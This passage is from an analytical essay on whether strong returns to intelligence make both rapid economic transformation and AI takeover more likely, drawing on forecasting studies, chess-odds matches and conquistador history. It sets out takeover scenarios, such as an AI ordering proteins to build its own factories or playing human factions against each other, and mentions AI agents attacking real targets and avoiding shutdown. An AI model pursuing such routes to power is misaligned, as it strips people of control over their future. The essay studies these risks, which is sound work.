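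An average can hide a recent rise, though. If the first eight points had added only 1% each, the last eight would have added almost 18% each, which is above the threshold. Those two numbers are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

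Such an acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become far better at improving code and algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without becoming much better at messier work. Cognitive reinvestment would then bring forward very capable AI research systems by much more than it brings forward AI's transformation of the rest of the economy.

### Why takeover looks more likely too

If returns to intelligence are high, a small lead may be enough to take over. In the most extreme of Yudkowsky's scenarios, the leading AI is only seven days ahead of its nearest competitor when a burst of progress turns that lead into a huge technological gap. If capability doubles once a year, a seven-day lead makes the leader about 1.3% more capable, but if it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable. Rival AI systems and their owners would then have little chance of restraining the leader.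 Cunningham and colleagues also warn that fairly small gaps in technical skill between AI companies could lead to large gaps in power.

Developers would also have fewer chances to correct their mistakes. In the invented example, suppose a dangerous fault first shows itself when AI is 4 times as capable as today, and developers get one chance to fix it each time capability doubles. If AI can take over at 8 times today's level, they get one chance, but if it can't do so until 256 times, they get six. With an even chance of success each time, the fault survives half the time in the first case and less than 2% of the time in the second. The second figure is probably too low, because a fault that survives one attempt may survive the next for the same reason, but six chances are still much better than one.

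An AI that designs its own successor might pass on a fault before anyone has found it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control, which would make monitoring and securing AI systems more important. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that by default people won't have time for slow trial and error. They say aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems for us, but other problems will arrive before it does. High returns to intelligence therefore also help people trying to make AI safe, if they have AI they can trust early enough.

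Warnings would be shorter as well. When Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and he shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. Yudkowsky points out that Fermi had that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. With the same multiplication factor *k* and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could also calculate in advance when the reaction would start, but nobody understands intelligence well enough to make that calculation for AI. In Burtsev's model, progress can become self-amplifying before anyone notices, because at first it looks like ordinary fast progress.

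The same model also gives some reassurance, because an improvement can't feed back into research until developers have built and deployed the next system. If that takes six months and each gain produces 1.5 times as much further gain, the extra progress can't double faster than about every ten months. That is fast, but it gives people far longer to react than if the progress doubled every few days.

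Hanson thinks innovation is gradual, so he expects powerful AI to be far off and to give plenty of clear warning signs before it becomes dangerous. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that now probably isn't the right time to put effort into reducing the risk.

Human control of resources would also offer less protection than on the bottleneck view, where an AI couldn't quickly replace the power stations, factories and bank accounts that people own. An intelligent agent tries to get around obstacles, unlike the uranium in a reactor, which, as Yudkowsky notes, doesn't try to push the control rod back out. In his scenario for a sudden takeoff, an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build its own molecular factories. If anything like that worked, it would hardly matter who owned the existing factories.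 But the 72 hours covers only the laboratory's work. The AI would first have to know what to order, and the proteins would have to work as it predicted.

None of this gives an AI a reason to take over. The belief in strong returns implies at most that AI *could* do so, and misaligned goals are a separate premise. Yudkowsky agrees. He says that whether an AI's great power is good or bad depends strictly on its goals, and that larger returns on cognitive reinvestment mean more "policy-dependent variance", so that outcomes depend more on what people do about those goals. In rough terms,

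P(takeover) = P(AI could take over) × P(AI does take over, if it could).

Someone who puts the first factor at 90% and the second at 5% reports a risk of 4.5%. So does someone who puts them at 10% and 45%, although the two people disagree sharply about both factors. The factors aren't completely separate, because high returns leave developers less time to discover that an AI's goals are bad. That makes bad goals harder to fix, but it doesn't explain why an AI would have them.

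### Two invented worlds

The two forecasts can move together even if neither event causes the other. Imagine that there are only two ways the world could be, with these invented probabilities:

| | Transformation within ten years | Takeover at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Strong returns | 70% | 30% |
| Weak returns | 20% | 2% |

Within each world the two events are independent, so someone who knew which world she was in would learn nothing about takeover from seeing the transformation arrive. But nobody knows which world it is. Someone who is 90% sure of strong returns has to average over both:

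- transformation: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%
- takeover: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2% ≈ 27%

By the same calculation, someone who is only 10% sure of strong returns gets 25% for the first forecast and about 5% for the second. Every ten points of added confidence raises the first forecast by five points and the second by nearly three. If people differed only in that confidence, their two forecasts would be perfectly correlated.

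One person's forecasts of transformation and takeover are also linked. Someone who is 50% sure of strong returns starts with a 45% chance of transformation within ten years and a 16% chance of takeover. If the transformation does arrive in that time, she should become about 78% sure that returns are strong and raise her estimate of takeover to about 24%. Her estimate rises because the transformation is evidence about which world she is in, not because it makes takeover more likely. In this example, delaying the transformation, for instance with a tax on robots, would not have reduced the danger.

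In reality, the events probably affect each other. A fast transformation would leave people less time to prepare, and a takeover would transform the world. If they do, the forecasts are more strongly connected than in the example.

### Where the forecasts come apart

Other beliefs can break the connection. The table uses the same two worlds and changes one assumption at a time.

| Belief | Transformation within ten years | Takeover at any time |
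|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of strong returns | 65% | 27% |
| The same, but confident in alignment (takeover a tenth as likely in each world) | 65% | 3% |
| The same, but intelligence is hard to build (transformation within ten years a tenth as likely in each world) | 6.5% | 27% |
| 10% sure of strong returns, but AI is dangerous even with weak returns (takeover 20% likely in that world) | 25% | 21% |

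A person who is confident in alignment can expect an early transformation and hardly worry about AI takeover. But an AI that reliably obeyed its owner could give that owner a decisive strategic advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore includes proposals to prevent an extreme concentration of power, for example by spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries.

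Someone can also think that intelligence would be very powerful but that nobody will build much more of it soon. She might believe that researchers lack some important idea, or that they will run short of chips, electricity or data. Politics could delay them too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. None of these delays would make a very capable AI less dangerous once it existed. But they would give people longer to prepare, so 27% is probably too high for anyone who expects people to use that time well.

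The last row describes someone who expects little from any single AI but still sees danger. That danger could come from the number of AIs, for example. Yudkowsky describes a world in which many AI projects freely trade improvements and none gets far ahead, roughly as Hanson expects. People could still fall behind, because new ways of thinking don't transfer easily into human brains. He compares humans in that world to poor countries whose laws keep out foreign investment, which can stay poor indefinitely. Each AI might be no cleverer than a good employee, but there could be billions of them, and they might gradually come to own most of the economy. To take over, they would still have to cooperate with one another, or at least stop cooperating with us, and large numbers don't guarantee that.

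People could also become dependent on AI gradually. Companies, courts and armies might hand over decisions one at a time, because each time the AI was cheaper or quicker. Thirty years later, there might be nobody left who could run the power grid without it. People might then be unable to take back control even from mediocre AI systems that had never planned to take over. Whether this counts as takeover depends partly on the definition, but it would if the systems went on controlling humanity's future after people wanted them to stop.

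Hanson's view shows why a forecast of AI takeover needs a date. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Richard Hanania, who interviewed him, reports that Hanson doubts AI will suddenly become far more capable, but predicts that artificial life will eventually conquer the earth and that its rulers will probably be very unlike us. Hanania still considers him much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, because Hanson doesn't claim that this is bound to happen in our lifetimes. The two might give similar answers to a survey that asked only whether AI would ever take over, but their answers about the next twenty years would be very different.

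### Lawful use and attack

Social limits slow lawful uses of AI more than they slow attacks, because attackers skip the adoption process. So someone can be right that AI will take decades to transform medicine and still expect it to do serious harm to hospitals soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this point about misuse in May 2026, in a reply to Derek Thompson, a writer who agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its risks justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on a single chokepoint. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have spent decades trying to stop through diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force. This worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium,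 which is hard to get. They think AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the leading systems within months. People would therefore keep getting around restrictions on release, which would also deny useful tools to honest users.

Advanced chips are a partial exception, because they are hard to make and the United States restricts their export. Narayanan and Kapoor call those restrictions modest and doubt the controls can do much to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They also think testing models before release could help if it gives defenders more time.

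Resilience is a good answer in some cases. The maker of a widely used program can have AI search for flaws before release, and one repair can protect millions of computers. But somebody has to install the repair, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue, when discussing the economy, that organisations adopt new things slowly. If attackers and defenders have equally good AI and both find the same flaw on a Monday, the attacker can use it on Tuesday, but a hospital that has to test every update might not install the repair for three weeks. Slow adoption therefore delays the defence as well as the transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, and warn that policymakers who keep putting it off may have to resort to harsher, less effective measures.

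An AI that wanted to take over wouldn't wait for permission either. But to stay in control after a successful attack, it would need something like Cotra's self-sufficient AI population or people to keep its machines running, so the physical limits that slow lawful projects would apply to it too.

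## Whether people's forecasts divide along this belief

If a belief in strong returns raises both forecasts, as in the example with two invented worlds, people who expect AI to speed up technology should also be more afraid of it. Cotra thinks they are, and she called the correlation "very strong" on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025. She was drawing on years of conversations with people on every side and had not measured the correlation in a sample. She was also comparing "reasonable" accelerationists with people who fear extinction. Both groups hold strong views about policy, and comparing two extremes without the middle usually makes a correlation look stronger than it is. The comparison also leaves out people who expect explosive progress and look forward to it.

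### Two timelines under one name

Most of Cotra's DealBook panel expected AGI soon but little upheaval. In a 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, she argues that this combination of views has become common. A decade ago, debates about AI risk were often about whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. Now even people who doubt the danger often expect AGI within ten years, but Cotra suspects many of them think AI will take a very long time to transform the real world. Two people can therefore give the same date for AGI and disagree about almost everything that happens afterward.

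Cotra proposes asking about physical technology instead. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year? Someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI would first improve itself for some months and then produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the view she calls "slow", AI must also automate chip factories and mines, so the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. She suspects most sceptics would answer that progress might go modestly faster, or that AI might only keep it from slowing down.

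How fast technology advances greatly affects how much power a country gains from a lead. If each calendar year brings 100 years of progress at the old pace, a country with a six-month lead is 50 years ahead by that measure, but if each year brings only a year and a half of progress, the same country is nine months ahead.

Some of the gap between the two timelines comes from different definitions of AGI, as Cotra acknowledges. Suppose two people expect a transformed world in 2045. One says AGI arrived in 2025, and the other, who sets a higher bar, expects it in 2040. The first seems to believe in a 20-year takeoff and the second in a 5-year one, though they may expect the same events. Her yardstick avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure returns to intelligence alone. Someone might expect rapid progress because they think robots will be cheap to build, rather than because they think clever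 planning achieves so much.

Wiblin asked Cotra why people who have heard each other's arguments still disagree about growth by a factor of a thousand or more. She answered that each side already has an explanation for why the other is wrong. People who expect slow change point out that television, computers and the internet never appeared as a jump in economic growth, although somebody always predicted a revolution. They distrust any detailed story about AI building robots, because such stories tend to leave out the delays. People who expect fast change look much further back, to about 3000 BC, when growth was perhaps 0.1% a year, and conclude that growth need not stay at 2%. They think the proposed bottlenecks might keep growth below 1,000%, but see no reason for it to stop at 2%, or even 10%. If Cotra is right, more debate may not bring the sides much closer.

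### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute organised such a debate in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study and has employed Cotra, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

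Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but neither changed its forecasts much. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or a collapse with no recovery) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%.

| Median forecast | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
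| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | Year 2450 | Year 2045 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

This is the best quantitative support for Cotra's diagnosis. The groups agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100, but their growth forecasts didn't overlap. The highest forecast among the sceptics was 11.2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 15%. The sceptics also expected about 350 years to pass between very capable AI and AI that decides what happens. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked why, the sceptics gave reasons that are mostly bottlenecks: important tasks might still need people, physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones, and society might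 choose not to use the technology widely.

But the organisers chose the participants because they disagreed about risk, so any other difference between superforecasters and people recommended by effective altruists would also correlate with their views on risk. For example, the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps than the sceptics did, which might explain both their growth forecasts and their fear.

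Disagreement about growth also can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the groups disagreed only about how likely explosive growth is, and agreed about how dangerous the world would be with and without it. To make the sceptics' implied risk as low as possible, assume too that AI is dangerous only if such growth happens. The concerned group's medians then imply a 47% chance of catastrophe given explosive growth (20 divided by 43). With a 2% chance of growth, the sceptics should put the risk at about 0.9%, nearly eight times what they said. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from questions with different end dates. Still, it suggests that the difference in growth forecasts could account for most of the gap in percentage points, but that the sceptics also have other reasons for confidence.

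The participants also disagreed about what explosive growth would imply for the risk. If they learned it was coming, ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. In the two-world example, news of a transformation always raises the estimate of takeover, because it shows that AI is powerful. Some forecasters thought that growth above 15% would also show that people had learned to control AI, which the example leaves out. A catastrophe could also prevent the growth, so learning that growth is coming gives a worried person some reason to lower their estimate. Six of the eleven concerned participants would lower theirs.

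Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of the disagreement about risk: how soon AI will far exceed people at everything relevant, how often it will develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would still be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The difficulty of killing everyone is closest to returns to intelligence. In a survey after the project, one participant wrote that one of the sceptics' best arguments was that intelligence might not be enough, since "it may require more data, energy, robot bodies, etc". Both groups also treated the goals of AI systems as important, but those are a separate matter from returns to intelligence.

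The groups also started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics assumed that things usually change slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. That is close to the strong view's argument from humans and chimpanzees. Evidence about capability alone may do little to change either group's assumptions. One sceptic gave a 75% chance that by 2030 a robot would be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and said that this wouldn't change their 1.1% estimate of catastrophe.

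### Capability and impact in separate questions

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people how fast AI would progress by 2030 and then what would happen to the American economy at each pace of progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026.

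In the fastest of the three scenarios, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance by 2030, and another 47% to a moderate scenario in which AI can run partly autonomous laboratories. Yet the median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% around 2050, and only 3.5% even if the fastest scenario came true.

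Unlike the DealBook panellists, these economists couldn't assume a weaker meaning of AGI, because under the written description they were given, a capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. So their belief that growth would stay nearly normal even with very capable AI wasn't just a confusion over words. Their reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. They weren't very sure, though, and in the fastest scenario their 80% range for growth around 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

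Karger and colleagues then measured how much each question contributed to the experts' disagreement, and found that it came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. As an invented example, suppose growth will be 3.5% in the fastest scenario and 2% otherwise. Someone who raises the chance of that scenario from 10% to 30% raises her overall growth forecast by 0.3 percentage points. Someone who keeps the economists' 14% chance but expects growth of 10% in that scenario, not 3.5%, raises hers by 0.9 points.

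This supports the half of Cotra's claim about where people disagree. It can't support the other half, because the study mainly measures growth, work, inequality and policy rather than takeover. The fastest scenario also includes excellent robots, so someone who expects little growth from it may think laws and customers will limit growth, yet still believe that intelligence is very good at getting robots built.

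Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters differed in how important they thought AI safety was. They are divided by their views on control, and a person could hold either view whatever they thought about returns to intelligence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of expert debates, finds that people who argue about existential risk mostly disagree about causes and predictions rather than about which outcomes would be good. In its example, a debate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the experts disagreed about whether society's record of developing countermeasures is evidence about a risk that allows no second chance.

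None of these studies isolates the belief in returns to intelligence. To test Cotra's claim, researchers would have to ask the same people how much a given gain in intelligence would achieve with today's laboratories and machines, when they expect AGI, how likely AGI is to have bad goals, and how likely takeover is. They could then check whether answers about returns to intelligence predicted answers about takeover among people who agreed on when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to have bad goals. The participants would have to come from outside the communities where people who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the others.

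### What would change two people's minds

Cotra has also tried to find out what evidence would settle her disagreement with Narayanan, in a conversation the magazine Asterisk published in April 2025 as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan argued that AI has to learn many jobs inside real organisations, where mistakes can do serious harm and people don't want to be experimented on, and that this limits how fast it can develop. Cotra thought AI companies might get around the limit by training systems on games, code and simulations until they could learn a messy job from a few examples.

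They agreed that this transfer was worth watching. Narayanan said that strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. A general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would also shift his view a lot. As a toy test of the kind of context he thought AI lacked, he played rock-paper-scissors with each new model. He let the model move first and won every time, and some models then congratulated him on his skill.

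Cotra was less explicit about what would reassure her, but she said she would worry less if AI needed billions of examples for each job, because the harms would then appear first in small forms and people would have many chances to deal with them. She feared that ten million practice runs on video games might instead cut the number of real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand.

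The evidence since then is hard to interpret. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that AI systems can act against real targets outside a controlled test. That is closer than a high puzzle score to the kinds of transfer Cotra cares about most, such as surviving in the wild and avoiding shutdown. But hacking takes place in software, where practice is easy, so the attack is weak evidence about tasks involving weddings or legal clients. Cotra also pointed out that outsiders who don't know what a model trained on can't tell whether it has transferred a skill from other tasks or practised it directly.

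Narayanan also said he might consider slowing AI development if attackers were gaining on defenders as AI improved. He wanted regular contests between automated attack and defence, like one that the American defence research agency DARPA ended in 2016. A single attack can't show which side is gaining.

The other indicator was how far AI companies defer to their own systems. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing inside the companies and finding AI leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving significant sums of money. He replied that this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. That reply is hard to reconcile with his statement earlier in the conversation that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies.

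This indicator has moved. By October 2025 some chief executives were saying that AI wrote 90% of their companies' code. Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold productivity gain, which points the same way, as does Amodei's account of why progress has sped up. These claims come from the companies themselves, and self-reports can mislead. In METR's randomised trial of an earlier generation of tools, software developers who used AI took longer to finish their tasks. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she didn't expect that result to last.

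A programmer can let AI write all her code and still make every decision herself. So Cotra would rather know what share of a company's code changes AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. She argues that requiring people to approve everything limits how fast progress can go.

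## How much a cognitive advantage is worth against an opponent with more resources

An AI that tried to gain power against human wishes would probably start with less money, fewer weapons and weaker legal rights than the people trying to stop it. Better planning could make up for these disadvantages on the strong view, but usually couldn't on the bottleneck view. In chess, people can measure how much material a lead in skill is worth, which nobody can do in most real contests.

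### Chess with missing pieces

Strong chess players have long given odds, which means starting without one of their pieces to even up the game. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, to play people this way. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that starting without a knight is about as big a handicap as starting without three pawns, while a missing rook is equivalent to about four pawns and a missing queen to about eight.

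| Missing piece | Cost in pawns | Human's time | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster | 1, 5, 2 |
| Knight | 3 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players | 13, 2, 1 |
| Rook | 4 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players to international masters, average rating 2166 | 18, 8, 5 |
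| Rook | 4 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Queen | 8 | 1 minute | Players rated over 3000 for one-minute games on the website Lichess | 338, 50, 58 |

(Lichess ratings run far above the official ones in the other rows.)

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) billed the match as the first knight-odds exhibition at a slow time limit. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the program, reported the result in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day, the team let Leela examine 30,000 positions a move, up from 20,000, and it didn't lose again. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the official rankings, lost 8½–½ at the same odds with only three minutes a game, plus two seconds a move. Nakamura did better than other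 top-50 players, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win, according to Kaufman in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*.

Humans were much harder for Leela to beat when they had more time to think. Leela moved quickly in all these games, so a longer limit helped only the human. At rook odds it performed like a player rated 2909 when the humans had three minutes, but like one rated 2321 when they had ninety. A player with an advantage of about 600 Elo points is expected to score 97%, compared with 50% in an even match.

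In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026), Scott Alexander uses chess to estimate how far human experts fall short of the best possible performance. He says that a one-pawn handicap was once enough for humans to beat the best programs, and that it now takes 2.4 pawns. He gives no source, but the 2.4-pawn figure fits the slow games fairly well. The Leela team thinks rook odds make a fair slow game for a player rated about 2400 and knight odds for one rated about 2600, so a pawn is worth around 200 rating points. At that rate, 2.4 pawns would be fair for a player rated 2720, roughly the level of the top-50 grandmasters in the table.

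The figure is much too low for fast games. Those same grandmasters scored only about 25% at a four-pawn handicap, which suggests that a fair handicap would be nearer five. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a direct test at about that level, in which Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to beat a version of Leela that gave up its queen in return for the opponent's knight. More than a dozen masters and grandmasters tried, with three minutes each and up to one extra second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. In one-minute games, programs already win most of the time without their queen, although Alexander mentions an AI model whose answers suggested that no program ever could.

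Online results may overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that people who start winning get bored and stop, while those who lose keep trying, and that people copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. The slow rook-odds games in the table are better evidence, because the players met at a club in Jerusalem and competed for prize money. Many were teenagers, probably stronger than their ratings, so 2321 may understate Leela's performance.

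Those games also show how skill overcomes material. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponents made mistakes. No human won with an accuracy score below 97%, and some lost with 90–92%. But a commenter on the LessWrong post, who had played about 15 ordinary games in his life, beat a version missing both bishops and both knights on his ninth try. He traded pieces until Leela had so few moves that he could check each one for danger. A material lead is much safer when the other side has few options, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for "least privilege".

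Training Leela specifically to beat humans also made a large difference. Its odds versions practised against a program that imitates human play, so they learned which positions people handle badly. A commenter on *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* says it looks for the trickiest move rather than the strongest. Komodo Dragon, another very strong program, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters, according to Marcogio9 (2024), *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games*. In an earlier forum thread, *Some handicap results and conclusions*, Kaufman thought knight odds against Komodo would be fair for a player rated about 2000. The fair opponent for Leela is rated 600 points higher.

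Chess leaves out most of what makes a struggle for power difficult. Both players see the whole board and know all the rules, so neither has to find out what the other owns or wants. The human can't call in a hundred friends or switch the computer off. Leela's odds versions had played over a million games by December 2025, but nobody can practise taking over a government. Some of the missing features would help the cleverer side, though. A chess player can't hide a piece, invent a new one, or persuade enemy pieces to change sides, whereas defections are common in real wars and decided one of the most famous conquests in history.

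### Small forces that took large states

Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) challenges the idea that an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited the emperor to a meeting and kidnapped him. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized a string of ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

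Kokotajlo doubts that this was luck, since all three came from the same small corner of Europe within a few decades. Better weapons can't fully explain it either, especially for Afonso, whose enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He concludes that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, including knowing whom to befriend, which promises they could break and when to take a hostage. An AI with a similar advantage might not need any new physical technology to gain power, because it could advise one human faction against another and end up as the real ruler.

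Almost every part of this explanation can be disputed, and the usual alternative is disease. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* says that smallpox contributed to the collapse of Aztec resistance, and an epidemic had killed an Inca emperor and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies and played no part in Afonso's success. He adds that even if disease had cut the Aztecs' and Incas' strength by 90%, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one. But a state that loses most of its people also loses commanders, harvests and clear lines of succession, so its power to resist could easily fall by much more than 90%.

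The huge ratios are misleading because the conquerors didn't fight alone. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés began the final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up about 1% of the attackers at most, and the two sides may have been nearly equal in number. Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* describes the Spanish as heavily dependent on allies such as the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons to fight.

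It would still be impressive if Cortés had manoeuvred all those people into serving his plan, but much of the evidence for his cunning comes from his own letters, his soldiers' accounts and a historian who interviewed him. "All of this is really just Spanish men aggrandizing their own story," the archaeologist David Carballo told Discover. The Tlaxcalans might equally have said that they were using a band of well-armed foreigners to get rid of an old enemy. They were wrong about who would rule afterwards, and anyone who plans to use a powerful AI against a rival should worry about making the same mistake.

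Weapons also mattered more in the Americas than the comparison with Afonso suggests. Neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had faced horses or steel swords, and they had little time to work out how to stop a cavalry charge. In the Indian Ocean the Portuguese had better ships, which were a large advantage in a campaign to seize ports.

Some conquistadors failed, though Kokotajlo says that there weren't many failed attempts for each success. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose larger force Cortés had beaten on the Mexican coast, later marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them survived. Narváez came from the same country as Cortés and had much the same equipment, but he found no empire whose ruler he could seize, and he won few allies. This suggests that success depended a good deal on what was there to exploit.

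In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said reading history books hadn't changed his overall opinion. I think he is right that counting soldiers is a poor way to predict who will win. The cases support the strong view's premise that an agent can start small and acquire resources, provided the people it meets are divided and don't understand what it intends.

These conquests are much weaker evidence about intelligence. Nobody has shown that the Spanish were cleverer than the Aztecs, and Kokotajlo traces their strategic edge to experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts along the African coast. In the notation *f*(*I*, *R*), experience is part of *R*, so the conquerors had an advantage in resources that a headcount leaves out. An AI would have no experience of conquest. Kokotajlo suggests that an intelligence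 advantage might substitute for it, but these cases can't test that.

Japan in the 1850s, by contrast, was far behind the Western powers in technology but kept its independence and modernised its army and industry within a few decades. It helped that Japan had some warning from what had happened elsewhere, and that it could buy and copy what the stronger side had.

### Cleverness and success among people

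If intelligence easily brought power, we would expect the cleverest people to run things. Sweden has unusually good data on this because its army used to test nearly every man at about 18, before they had established careers. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, matched the scores of more than a million men to their later careers. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. On a combined measure of cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and emotional stability, the median was in the top 5%.

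*The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men. Cognitive ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the average, with a slight dip at the very top that Kording and Marinescu also cite. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish politicians score higher than the people they represent, but not exceptionally high.

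The people at the top are clearly above average in ability, but about one man in six is as clever as the typical head of a large company. As a rough estimate, if ability and income both followed a bell curve, the top 1% of earners would be about 2.7 standard deviations above average in income. They are about 1 above average in ability, so the correlation would be about 1/2.7, or 0.37. Each extra standard deviation of ability would then go with 0.37 of a standard deviation of income. Someone ten standard deviations cleverer than average, far beyond any human, would on average rank about one in 10,000 for income, which would make them well off but nowhere near powerful enough to rule the world.

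The calculation depends on the assumption that the relationship stays linear, and nobody has any data from ten standard deviations above the mean. The existing data also can't separate what intelligent people are able to achieve from what they choose to do. A brilliant mathematician who never applies to run a company lowers the correlation, even though she might have run one well.

Katja Grace, who has led AI Impacts, makes the argument from everyday life in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She estimates that a person with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than an average person. Mensa, the club for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. She also notices that writers and comedians, who show off their cleverness, sometimes become very rich and famous, while engineers and scientists, who use theirs to make decisions about the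 world, do so less often. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, she would expect using it to pay at least as well as displaying it. (She allows that this may only reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners.)

The standard reply, from Yudkowsky, is that humans are too similar for this to teach us much. Grace anticipates this and answers that people's performance often varies widely. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random might be from 400 to 2,800 points. The human range therefore covers a large part of the scale from random play to the best human.

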